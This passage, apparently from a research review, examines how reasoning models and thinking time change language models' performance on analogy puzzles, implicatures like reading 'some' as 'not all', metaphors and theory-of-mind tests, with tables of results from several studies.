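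The reported gap is much larger for puzzles whose rules involve sums and differences. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the two studies, reports accuracy on the individual numbers that these rules determine. Reasoning models fell from 80.5% on the easier set to 63.0% on the harder one, and ordinary models fell from 59.3% to 4.4%.

Much of this gap probably comes from the answer format. In the published sample puzzles, each number takes only two values across the eight options, so a reasoning model choosing at random would get any given number right half the time. The ordinary models had to produce the missing panel themselves, and a random guess among 1,000 values is almost never right. If the reasoning models guessed whenever they could not work out a number, a score of 63.0% means they worked out about 26% of the numbers. Their lead over 4.4% would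 then shrink from 59 points to about 22.

Camposampiero and colleagues then made I-RAVEN-X harder in two ways. They added ten irrelevant attributes with random numbers as values to each panel. They also replaced exact values with probabilities, such as a 53% chance of 917, a 21% chance of 916 and a 26% chance of 918. Guessing would solve 12.5% of the puzzles.

| Version of I-RAVEN-X | o3-mini | R1 |
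|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| Uncertain values | 75.6 | 63.0 |
| Both | 17.0 | 23.2 |

Each change alone moderately reduced accuracy, and the two together brought both models close to chance. This is surprising because a model could have solved the puzzles as before by taking the most likely of the three values, which was always the true one. Some of o3-mini's failures may have been unfinished answers. It averaged about 18,500 tokens of reasoning against a limit of 25,000, and the scorer counted a missing answer as a choice of the first option. With more reasoning effort, it used about 54,000 tokens per puzzle and still solved only 31.0%. The limit can't explain R1's result, since R1 averaged about 7,100 tokens.

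Understanding a metaphor that compares a job to a jail also requires ignoring irrelevant features, but people know enough about jobs and jails to guess which features matter. Such knowledge doesn't help with the random numbers in the noisy puzzles. The researchers did not give these puzzles to ordinary models, so the collapse is not evidence that reasoning training made models worse at ignoring distractions.

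### Letter strings

In a letter-string problem, one must work out, for example, what "i j k l" should become if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e". In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including this one. Lewis and Mitchell objected that models had seen the normal alphabet many times, and tested them on scrambled alphabets and on symbols that were not letters. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), they compared three GPT models with 136 people, and the people did significantly better. Webb and colleagues replied in 2025 that models improved on scrambled alphabets when they could run code to help with steps such as counting.

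Some newer models handle scrambled alphabets well. Long and colleagues tested five models on 1,200 problems each, all using the same scrambled alphabet. For example, in an alphabet that begins m, q, a, t, z, if "m q a" becomes "m q t", then "q a t" should become "q a z". The problems covered six rules: extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with the next one, replacing the first letter with the previous one, deleting a repeated letter, correcting a wrong letter, and sorting. Half the problems used neighboring letters, and the rest used letters two places apart.

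| Model | Neighboring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

In the earlier study by Webb and colleagues, people scored 51.5% on the second kind, and every model except GLM-5.3 scored higher. Some of the averages combine very uneven results. With letters two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B corrected a wrong letter only 3% of the time but averaged about 75% on the other five rules. It could evidently use the unfamiliar order but had difficulty with some part of repairing a sequence.

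Long and colleagues did not test any model before and after reinforcement learning. They did vary the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4, which scored 89.3% on neighboring letters at low effort and 99.2% at high effort. This difference shows the effect of thinking within a single model. Across companies, slower models were not necessarily more accurate, and GLM-5.3 was both the slowest and the least accurate.

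### Words and stories

Verbal analogies, such as "drive : car :: burn : ?" (*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, 2024), are closer to ordinary language. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Liu, Ding and colleagues gave seven reasoning models 379 analogy questions collected from exams for people. The models scored between 83.1% and 90.5%. The researchers didn't test non-reasoning models, so these scores can't show what reasoning training contributed.

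A high score may also reflect word association rather than mapping. For "dog : puppy :: cat : ?", a model can answer "kitten" without looking at the first pair. *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (2025) compared eight models with 14,006 Dutch children aged 7 to 12. The models did at least as well as the children. After controlling for association, however, the researchers concluded that the models relied on it heavily.

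Story analogies make that shortcut harder to use. In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a set in which a model reads a base story and chooses which of two others is analogous to it. In one item, the base story is about a problem at work that ends in a reward. The wrong choice is also about work, so a model that matches topics would pick it, but it ends in rejection. The right choice is about a couple who reach their second anniversary after a series of hardships.

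The researchers gave two small models lists of the events in each story and asked them either to answer directly or to reason step by step first. They also tried a simple program that matched events by the similarity of their wording. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Method | Near analogies | Far analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 0.79 | 0.42 |
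| Llama-3.1-8B, answering directly | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Matching by wording | 0.67 | 0.24 |

When Qwen reasoned before answering, it did much better on near analogies and worse on far ones. The most likely explanation is that it went from guessing to favoring the story that looked more similar, as the wording program does. Llama had the same bias with or without reasoning, so step-by-step reasoning is not the only cause. The change in Qwen's results came from reasoning before answering rather than from training, but it is a reason to doubt that extra reasoning helps equally with all analogies.

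Larger models do far better than small ones at recognizing parallel stories. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, asked models to rank 20 stories by how closely they paralleled a given one, counting two stories as parallel if they illustrated the same proverb. One proverb, itself a metaphor, was that the most precious gold goes through the hottest furnace. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked a parallel story above an unrelated one 89% of the time. Two small Llama models did so 45% and 49% of the time, no better than chance. These models differ in size, age and developer as well as in reasoning training.

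Prompting also affects performance on analogies. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, both ordinary models, improved when they generated hints for themselves, and the larger versions matched or exceeded people. None of these studies of word and story analogies compares a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from. That comparison would take little compute on the OLMo checkpoints that Kou and colleagues used for implicature.

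### From puzzles to metaphors

If people and models use the same mapping process for puzzles and metaphors, training that improves one should improve the other at least a little. The puzzle results support this only weakly, because the clearest advantage of reasoning models on the matrices was in sums and differences, and better arithmetic does not help with understanding metaphors.

The two tasks also differ in which step is hard. According to *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025), language models often have as much trouble applying a relation to a new case as representing it. In a matrix puzzle, the possible rules are few and simple, and much of the difficulty is in applying them accurately to long rows of numbers. In "my job is a jail", the hard part is choosing the relation, which is then easy to apply. RLVR could make a model much better at applying rules without making it any better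 at choosing the relation.

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tests more of the choice of analogy, using 200 colored-grid puzzles based on everyday things and physical processes, such as ice melting when it touches hot water. The solver sees a few examples and has to draw the next grid. GPT-5.2 solved 48.3% of the puzzles at least once in 12 attempts, while undergraduates were right 58.4% of the time with one attempt each. On puzzles about pulleys, Gemini 3 Pro always named a suitable analogy and solved 67%, while GPT-5.2 never named one and solved none.

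A solver can sometimes complete even these puzzles without the analogy. One represents Kepler's second law, that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, but a solver can complete it just by noticing that the purple area stays the same size. Among the undergraduates, naming a valid analogy correlated only moderately (0.39) with drawing the right grid.

Grid, matrix and letter puzzles have answers that a program can check, so developers can use similar problems in RLVR, as Yang and colleagues did with logic and puzzles. A gain on these puzzles may therefore come from practice rather than transfer. Metaphors are much harder to train on this way. A checker for "my job is a jail" would have to accept both "I can't leave" and "every day is the same", and would presumably reject "they give me free meals", although a speaker joking about the staff canteen could mean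 exactly that.

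## Experiments that vary thinking time: implicature and theory of mind

Kou and colleagues varied how long 40 open models and seven closed ones could think, without changing their weights. This shows how a model's reasoning habits affect its understanding of everyday language, but not which training stage produced those habits, so the researchers also compared checkpoints.

### How thinking changes the reading of "some"

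In a typical item, the model reads that a speaker said "Some boys play" and judges, yes or no, whether the speaker thinks that not all of them do. Answering "yes" means the model took the implied reading rather than the literal one. Other items test whether the model takes "or" to imply "not both" and "good" to imply "not excellent". For metaphors and indirect answers, which have one correct reading, the researchers recorded accuracy instead.

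Each model answered with thinking off and with up to 8,192 tokens of thinking. Some models have no setting that turns thinking off, so the researchers gave them an empty thinking block instead. For GPT-5 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, they compared the lowest effort setting with the highest.

Theories of how people understand implicatures suggest opposite effects of more thinking. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson hold that working out an implicature takes effort, in which case more thinking should produce more "not all" readings. Stephen Levinson holds that listeners assume "not all" by default and drop it when the context or the literal meaning counts against it. On that view, a model that spends its thinking checking the literal meaning should produce fewer "not all" readings.

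Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models interpret "some" or "or" significantly more literally, when chance alone would have produced about two such results. The table shows the changes in percentage points for a few of the models. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Model | "Some" as "not all" | "Or" as "not both" | "Good" as "not excellent", and similar | Indirect answers (accuracy) |
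|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 | +6.5* |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 | +2.5* |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −0.3* | +3.2* |
| Llama 8B distilled from R1 | −50.0 | −57.6 | −32.9 | +26.0 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 | +6.2* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6* | +20.8 | +2.5* |

The core test had only about 30 items per word, so the individual figures are rough. On a larger set with 300 items per word, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's implied readings of both words by 37.7 points.

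The same thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Fig-QA, a test of metaphor comprehension, by 10.7 points, from 78.5% to 89.3%, and every Qwen3 model from 4B to 32B improved significantly. On Circa, a collection of indirect answers, Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points, and none of the 14 models tested on it got significantly worse. Qwen3-8B also gained 22.2 points on presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Ann's brother called" presupposes that Ann has a brother.

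These results are evidence against the idea that reasoning makes models worse at non-literal language in general. The loss occurs mostly with a few logical words, which have a precise meaning in mathematics and a looser one in conversation. By contrast, a metaphor such as "her lawyer is a shark" has no sensible literal reading for the model to choose instead.

The effect also appears in a model that didn't go through reinforcement learning itself. Thinking made both the 8B and 32B Qwen models more literal, although Qwen's developers made the 8B model by distillation from larger models and gave the 32B model the full reinforcement learning pipeline.

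### An early reading that the model later drops

Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after a set number of tokens and made it answer. A little thinking changed the share of implied readings in the opposite direction from a lot of thinking. The table gives the share at each limit.

| Thinking allowed | "Some" as "not all" | "Or" as "not both" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 37.4% |
| 128 tokens | 66.7% | 41.4% |
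| 512 tokens | 34.6% | 22.2% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Until the model stops | 1.3% | 1.0% |

For "some", the rate was 37.2 points above its starting level at 128 tokens and 21.8 points below it at 1,024. The researchers stopped the thinking by inserting a phrase that mentioned limited time, which could have affected the answer. But when they ended the thinking at 1,024 tokens without the phrase, the rate fell by about the same amount, 24.4 points.

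To find where the model's interpretation changed during reasoning, they also cut complete traces off at successive points and asked for an answer at each one. With no trace, Qwen3-8B gave the implied reading of "some" 35.8% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after the first 128 tokens and fell to 1.1% by the end. (These figures come from the larger set of items, so the starting figure differs slightly from the earlier one.) The researchers call this pattern "entertain, then cancel".

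Qwen3-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning fell without the early rise, while Qwen3.5-9B rose from 35.9% to 57.1% after 32 tokens and then fell to zero. The figures for Qwen3.5-9B are less reliable because many of its shortened traces did not lead to a usable answer.

In 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces about "some", the model gave the implied reading at one or more early cuts but a literal final answer. This probably overstates how often it changed its interpretation, because each trace had up to eight cuts, and a model whose answers vary at random would have up to eight chances to give the implied reading once. The average curve doesn't have this problem, and it shows the same fall.

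It is unclear what triggers the change. The researchers had predicted that words such as "technically" would come just before it, but such words preceded the change in only 20.6% of the traces that changed and appeared in 39.1% of the traces that did not.

The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. Starting Qwen3.5-9B's trace with one sentence about what the speaker intends to convey raised its rate of implied readings of "some" from 1.3% to 44.9%, slightly above its 39.7% rate without thinking. A sentence of the same length about careful reasoning raised the rate only to 11.5%. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence about intent raised the rate only from zero to 12.8%.

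Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar result for exaggerated prices. They gave models a worked example that considered the speaker's possible goals and what such items usually cost. The correlation between the models' interpretations and people's rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.37 to 0.60 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 0.53 to 0.56 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Examples that covered just one part of this reasoning worked about as well.

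Step-by-step prompting also reduced implied readings less than a model's built-in thinking did. Qwen3-32B gave the implied reading of "some" 65.4% of the time with thinking off, 46.2% when a prompt told it to reason step by step, and 15.4% with its thinking mode on. Something about how models have learned to reason, beyond writing out steps, therefore seems to favor the literal reading. This fits the theory that training makes a model use literal checking more often.

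Kou and colleagues tried using Qwen3-8B's answer from the first 128 tokens whenever a question concerned "some" or "or". Counting the implied reading as correct, this raised accuracy on new items from 1.2% to 20.5%, but the model still answered literally about four times in five.

### Exceptions and the wording of the question

Thinking can also make a model more inclined to say "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. To check for this, the researchers reworded the question so that "no" became the implied reading. Thinking then raised Qwen3-8B's share of implied readings by 22.7 points. Thinking moved the model towards "no" under both wordings, so part of the original 28-point fall may have had little to do with the meaning of "some".

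In another version, without yes-or-no labels, the model had to choose whether "Not all boys play" must be true, may be true or must be false, assuming that "Some boys play" is true. Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of implied readings here too, by 34.0 points. However, this wording practically calls for a logical deduction, for which "may be true" is the correct answer.

Other models provide stronger evidence of a literal shift. On the reworded question, thinking lowered implied readings of "some" by 11.7 points in gpt-oss-20b and by 31.7 points in Qwen3.5-9B. A tendency to say "no" can't explain these drops. At high effort, GPT-5 became more inclined to say "yes", doing so 26.9 points more often when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence. Even so, it gave fewer implied readings on the original question, where "yes" was the implied answer.

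The same checks explain most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's apparent exception. Thinking raised its implied readings of "some" by 21.2 points on the original question, but across all the logical words it lowered them by 13.0 points on the reworded question and by 9.7 points in the three-way version. Thinking had mostly made the model more likely to say "yes". Claude Opus 4.8 looks more like a real exception, because it shifted slightly towards the implied reading under both yes-or-no wordings and hardly changed in the three-way version.

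DeepSeek-V4 also showed the opposite effect. Thinking raised implied readings of "some" by 8.9 points in V4-Pro and 16.9 in V4-Flash. It also raised V4-Pro's implied readings of words such as "good" by 41.7 points. The researchers tested these models only with the original wording, so a drift towards answering "yes" could explain the increases.

An average can also combine large effects in opposite directions. In Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model, thinking lowered implied readings by 59.7 points when both sentences in an item contained a negation, but raised them by 56.2 points when only the first did. The overall fall of 16.7 points therefore poorly describes the effect on any particular kind of sentence.

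Kou and colleagues registered their predictions before the main runs, and several failed. Contrary to the effort theory, implied readings did not rise with thinking. The opposite theory did better, but its prediction failed for Qwen3-14B's average over all the logical words, which thinking left almost unchanged. The researchers had also thought thinking might make small models more literal and large ones less so, but it did not.

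Another prediction came from experiments in which people had to remember something while interpreting sentences. The researchers turned thinking off, put 2,048 words of irrelevant text before each question, and expected fewer implied readings. The rate of implied readings fell from 22.6% to 14.2% in Qwen3-8B but rose from 14.5% to 20.9% in Qwen3-14B. Four remedies they had planned in advance, including two kinds of further training on the model's own correct traces, also failed their preliminary tests.

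### Where in training the literal reading appears

The researchers had also predicted that the literal tendency would first appear during RLVR, not during supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often three models, answering without a reasoning trace, read "some" as "not all" after each training stage.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-Think 7B | 75.6% | 39.7% | 53.8% | 32.1% |
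| OLMo-2-7B | 43.6% | 42.3% | 37.2% | 24.4% |
| Tülu-3-8B | – | 46.2% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

The literal tendency appeared at a different stage in each model. In OLMo-3, the largest drop came when the model learned to imitate reasoning traces. In Tülu-3, it came during preference tuning, and reinforcement learning then changed nothing. In OLMo-2, reinforcement learning accounted for 12.8 of the 19.2 points lost.

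Kou and colleagues place the change at supervised fine-tuning in OLMo-3 and at preference tuning in Tülu-3. This summary leaves out the further 21.7 points that OLMo-3 lost during reinforcement learning. The rate fell steadily, to 47.4% after 100 steps, 41.0% after 500 and 32.1% at the end. The test set was small (26 items, scored three times), so the fall amounts to 17 answers out of 78. But a steady decline over training is less likely to be noise than a single low score would be.

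Reinforcement learning on mathematics didn't have this effect when developers applied it directly to a base model, as with the OLMo-3 version that stayed near 78%, possibly because reinforcement learning amplifies habits a model already has. A model that has learned to imitate reasoning traces may check literal meaning often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit, while a base model may rarely check it. The strategy account would predict this, but nobody has counted the strategies in these checkpoints.

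The other measures in OLMo-3 changed almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning. The share of cases in which the model took a word like "good" to mean "not excellent" fell from 39.5% to 5.3%, so reinforcement learning could reduce it little further. Accuracy on indirect answers rose from 67.0% to 76.8% at the same stage and was 74.7% in the finished model. Supervised fine-tuning therefore made the model much more literal about single words but better at working out what a reply meant.

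Thinking also made less difference to OLMo-3's answers as training went on. It lowered the rate of implied readings of "some" by 32.1 points after preference tuning but by only 2.6 points after reinforcement learning. Perhaps the model had come to give the literal answer even without thinking.

Xiaomi's MiMo-7B allows a similar comparison because the company released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each version's readings changed with thinking, in percentage points.

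| Test | MiMo-7B after SFT | MiMo-7B after RL |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" as "not all" | −60.3 | −44.9 |
| "Or" as "not both" | −40.4 | −39.4 |
| "Good" as "not excellent", and similar | −23.0 | −7.5 |
| Indirect answers (accuracy) | +20.4 | +26.3 |

Thinking made MiMo much more literal even before reinforcement learning. The effect was no larger afterwards and if anything smaller, though the margins of error for "some" and "or" overlap. A smaller effect could also mean that the later version was already more literal without thinking, as happened with OLMo-3.

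Distillation did not consistently make a model's default reading more literal either. The 7B Qwen model distilled from R1 read "some" as "not all" 85.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers used as the base model. DeepSeek had instead started from the version with extra training on mathematical text, so the 45-point difference includes the effect of that training as well as that of distillation.

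### Is the literal reading a mistake?

People differ in whether they take "some" to imply "not all". In a 2004 experiment described by Kou and colleagues, Lewis Bott and Ira Noveck asked adults about sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is literally true but misleading, since all elephants are. Adults who rejected these sentences took longer than those who accepted them, and a short deadline made rejections less common. Later researchers found that holding something in memory also reduced rejections. Others dispute that the "not all" reading takes extra time, and in some experiments people reached it immediately.

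In several such studies, 54% to 100% of adults rejected sentences of this kind, so accepting one is normal, although most people don't. Qwen3-8B accepted 96.7% of them even without thinking, so thinking could hardly have made it more literal.

Children accept these sentences more often than adults do. But on a three-point scale, children tend to give them the middle rating, which suggests that they notice the problem and tolerate it. A yes-or-no test would miss this in children and could miss it in a model.

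Many of the test sentences also have no context. Someone who reads only "Some teenagers criticize Guy" doesn't know whether the speaker has heard from every teenager. John Stuart Mill argued that we can infer "not all" from "some" only if we assume the speaker knows whether "all" is true, so a careful reader could reasonably decline to make that inference here. The literal answer is then unusual, but it shouldn't be called wrong.

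The researchers also wrote scenarios that specified what the speaker knew. A panel of annotators judged 24 of them and found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked every object and all fit the description, but acceptable whenever the speaker had checked only part of the set. A good listener should treat these cases differently. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's readings differed by only 4.2 points between them. The larger gpt-oss-120b distinguished them well at low effort, by 84.0 points, but by only 62.5 at high effort.

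These results are better evidence of a deficit than the drops in score on isolated sentences, because here the context determines which reading is right. In gpt-oss-120b, more thinking made the deficit worse. Most of the other models made little use of what the speaker knew, with or without thinking.

### Taking an implicature back

A listener also has to give up an implicature when the speaker withdraws it. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ImplicatureX, a collection of 271 short texts and conversations. In one example, Bo offers to help, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could buy them. Aya then adds that Cai must have done it by now, which cancels the implicature.

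A model counts as recognizing an implicature if it gives the implied belief a higher probability than its opposite, and as recognizing the cancellation if that probability falls after the second remark. The table shows the percentage of items that models got right with thinking off and on. The conversations in the table come from recorded telephone calls.

| Model | Recognizes "not all" | Recognizes implicature in conversation | Cancels "not all" | Cancels implicature in conversation |
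|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 → 80 | 42 → 38 | 83 → 96 | 64 → 74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89 → 59 | 42 → 42 | 67 → 98 | 64 → 88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96 → 94 | 48 → 42 | 98 → 98 | 78 → 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 → 67 | 50 → 46 | 89 → 91 | 32 → 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89 → 83 | 44 → 44 | 87 → 94 | 38 → 36 |
| People | 100 | 78 | 100 | 92 |

With thinking on, all five models recognized the "not all" implicature less often, and four were better at cancelling it. The Qwen models could think for only 512 tokens. When Kou and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-8B without that limit, recognition fell further, to 65%.

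The drop in recognition may partly reflect a change in how readily the models say "true". The correct answer is "true" for every implied belief in the recognition test, so a model that always agreed would score 100%. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues checked for this by removing the speaker's words and asking only about the belief. Llama 3.3 70B still accepted every "not all" statement, and Qwen3-8B without thinking accepted 98% of them. The high scores without thinking are therefore weak evidence that the models had understood "some". The test also has only 46 "not all" items, so Qwen3-8B's fall from 100% to 80% amounts to nine answers.

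A general tendency to agree is a less likely explanation for the improvement in cancellation, because that score depends on a change between two answers from the same model. Thinking seems to help the Qwen models detect that a speaker has withdrawn an implication.

The GPT models' low cancellation scores in conversation may be misleading. The researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. If a model rejected the implied belief all ten times at the start, the estimate was zero and could not fall, so the model failed the cancellation test however well it understood the second remark.

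All five models scored 50% or lower at recognizing implicatures in real conversation, while people scored 78%. Thinking did not reduce this gap for any of the models.

### Theory of mind: worse or more robust?

Two studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether reasoning helps models infer what people believe and feel. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three tests. HiToM has stories in which people move objects between containers while others are out of the room. Its questions nest up to four beliefs, such as where one person thinks another thinks a third thinks an object is. ToMATO has questions about what speakers in a conversation think or feel. ToMBench covers a wider range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions.

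| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |

The reasoning models scored higher in every comparison on ToMBench, lower in every comparison on ToMATO, and lower in three of five on HiToM. Only the Qwen rows use the same weights on both sides of the comparison.

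Gong and colleagues argue that prolonged thinking hurts performance because a model can overwrite a correct first impression. On HiToM, most of R1's wrong answers were very long, and the most common length was 8,000 to 10,000 characters. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest.

The output limit may be a simpler explanation for at least some of this. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the limit is about 8,200 characters, close to where R1's errors peaked. Many of the responses near that length may have ended before the model gave an answer, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

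Several of the researchers' other results fit this explanation. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose to 70.6%, far above its scores with thinking off or unrestricted. When they removed the 15 or so answer options from the questions, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. They attribute R1's increase to models matching options instead of reasoning when options are given. But a model with no options to consider would also be more likely to finish in time.

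ToMATO gives somewhat better evidence of harm because long wrong answers were less common there, but the losses were small, from 0.5 to 5.7 points.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) concluded instead that reasoning makes models harder to confuse. It follows a dispute from 2023. Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass standard theory-of-mind tests about as well as nine-year-olds, but *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) found that small changes to the test stories made GPT-3 fail.

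De Haan and his co-authors wrote 14 new questions based on the same kinds of change. Anthropic's Claude earned 10 of 14 points with thinking on and 7 with thinking off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and got half a point. They take such corrections as a sign that the model had the ability but didn't reliably use it.

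All the models did badly on four of the questions, even with thinking on. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is away Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is in plain view, so he should see it as soon as he comes in. De Haan and colleagues suggest the models cannot picture the scene. It seems at least as likely that Claude recognized a famous type of puzzle and gave the usual answer.

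The researchers also looked at benchmark results from an earlier study. On one test, more reasoning effort raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 62.5% to 99.5% on questions about false beliefs, but lowered it from 65.5% to 28.5% on questions about true ones, so its average stayed at 64%. With more effort, the model assumed more often that someone was mistaken, which helped only on the false-belief questions. A test with only those questions would have shown a large improvement.

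The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Gong and colleagues found that moderate thinking helped on HiToM, and many of the failures they blame on longer thinking may come from the output limit. The evidence for robustness is also weak, since the difference for Claude is 3 points on 14 questions. De Haan and colleagues credit the gain to RLVR, but Claude had the same training whether thinking was on or off. They acknowledge that they would need a comparison with a base model, and that they can't say how large the effect is.

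One of their questions tested sarcasm. A boy is cleaning the kitchen for his father when a bag of flour falls out of a cabinet and bursts. The father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude earned full marks for its explanation with thinking off. With thinking on, it considered sarcasm but then decided that the father hadn't noticed the flour. This is only one story, but Claude gave up the implied meaning much as the models that began by reading "some" as "not all" did.

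## Training experiments that reward correct interpretation

Several teams have used reinforcement learning to train models on metaphor, sarcasm, implied meaning and theory of mind, rewarding only the final answer. In nearly every case, the models got better at the task they practiced. This suggests that outcome rewards don't seem to damage interpretation on their own, and that any harm from RLVR on mathematics more likely comes from the choice of tasks. This is an inference from separate experiments, since none of these teams trained one copy of a model on mathematics and another on interpretation, then gave both the same test of figurative language.

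### True-or-false statements about pictures

A drawing of a person at a fork in the road usually stands for a life-changing decision. *MetaphorStar* makes the meaning of such pictures checkable by using statements that are either true or false. GPT-4.1 wrote about ten statements for each of 1,434 pictures, based on a description of the picture and its accepted meaning. Some statements concern the metaphor and others plain visual facts. In training, the model describes the picture, analyzes what it implies and answers T or F. Half of the reward is for a correct answer and half is for following the required format.

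The researchers used reinforcement learning to train three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 984 statements about 100 pictures. They also trained the 7B model to imitate Claude 3.7's reasoning about the same statements, either instead of reinforcement learning or before it.

| Training of the 7B model | True or false | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 46% | 2.34 |
| SFT | 42% | 28% | 3.34 |
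| RL | 70% | 74% | 3.22 |
| SFT, then RL | 56% | 28% | 3.66 |

The researchers evidently scored the first column by picture, since the test covers 50 pictures and every score is a multiple of 2%. The model probably got credit for a picture only when it judged every statement about it correctly, which would explain how a score could be below the 50% expected from guessing on single statements. If so, the rise from 28% to 70% means that accuracy on single statements rose from roughly 88% to 96%.

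The multiple-choice result is more informative because the model was never trained on that format. A gain of 28 points is too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 pictures.

Imitation lowered the multiple-choice score, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's output. Imitation sharply reduced that variety, while reinforcement learning alone hardly changed it. Another, simpler explanation may be that a model that has copied hundreds of answers ending in T or F keeps answering T or F when it should choose a lettered option. The researchers think the open-ended scores were high after imitation only because the judge, GPT-4o, wrongly rated long and sometimes contradictory answers as thorough.

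Training on metaphors did not reduce the models' general ability. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model scored about 3 points higher on average across ten visual reasoning tests and 0.3 points higher across 14 tests of general image understanding. The 32B model's 2.9-point gain in reasoning is less reliable because more than half of it came from one test. Before this training, the 32B model scored 33.6 on that test, below the 3B model's 42.3, probably because it failed to give its answers in the right form. Without that test, its average gain is 1.4 points. The researchers attribute these gains to the metaphors, but they did not train a copy on true-or-false statements about ordinary photographs, which might have worked as well.

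### Sarcasm, humor, offense and metaphor

Imitation was a better starting point in *Reasoning Beyond Literal* (Cheshmi, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 3B version of the same model. The model had to decide whether a captioned image was sarcastic, humorous, offensive or metaphorical, with a separate yes-or-no question for each style. It first imitated the reasoning of a 90B Llama model, then went through RLVR with the datasets' labels as the correct answers.

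To test transfer, the researchers also trained the model to imitate reasoning about one style, then applied RLVR on another. The table shows accuracy on the style named at the top of each column.

| Training | Sarcasm | Humor | Offense | Metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 49.8 | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| SFT on the same style, no RL | 83.9 | 70.7 | 52.2 | 62.2 |
| RL only | 72.2 | 65.9 | 48.3 | 59.2 |
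| SFT on sarcasm, then RL | 86.8 | 75.4 | 52.6 | 61.5 |
| SFT on humor, then RL | 84.6 | 78.9 | 56.9 | 61.1 |
| SFT on offense, then RL | 73.3 | 73.3 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| SFT on metaphor, then RL | 77.0 | 69.6 | 50.8 | 69.2 |

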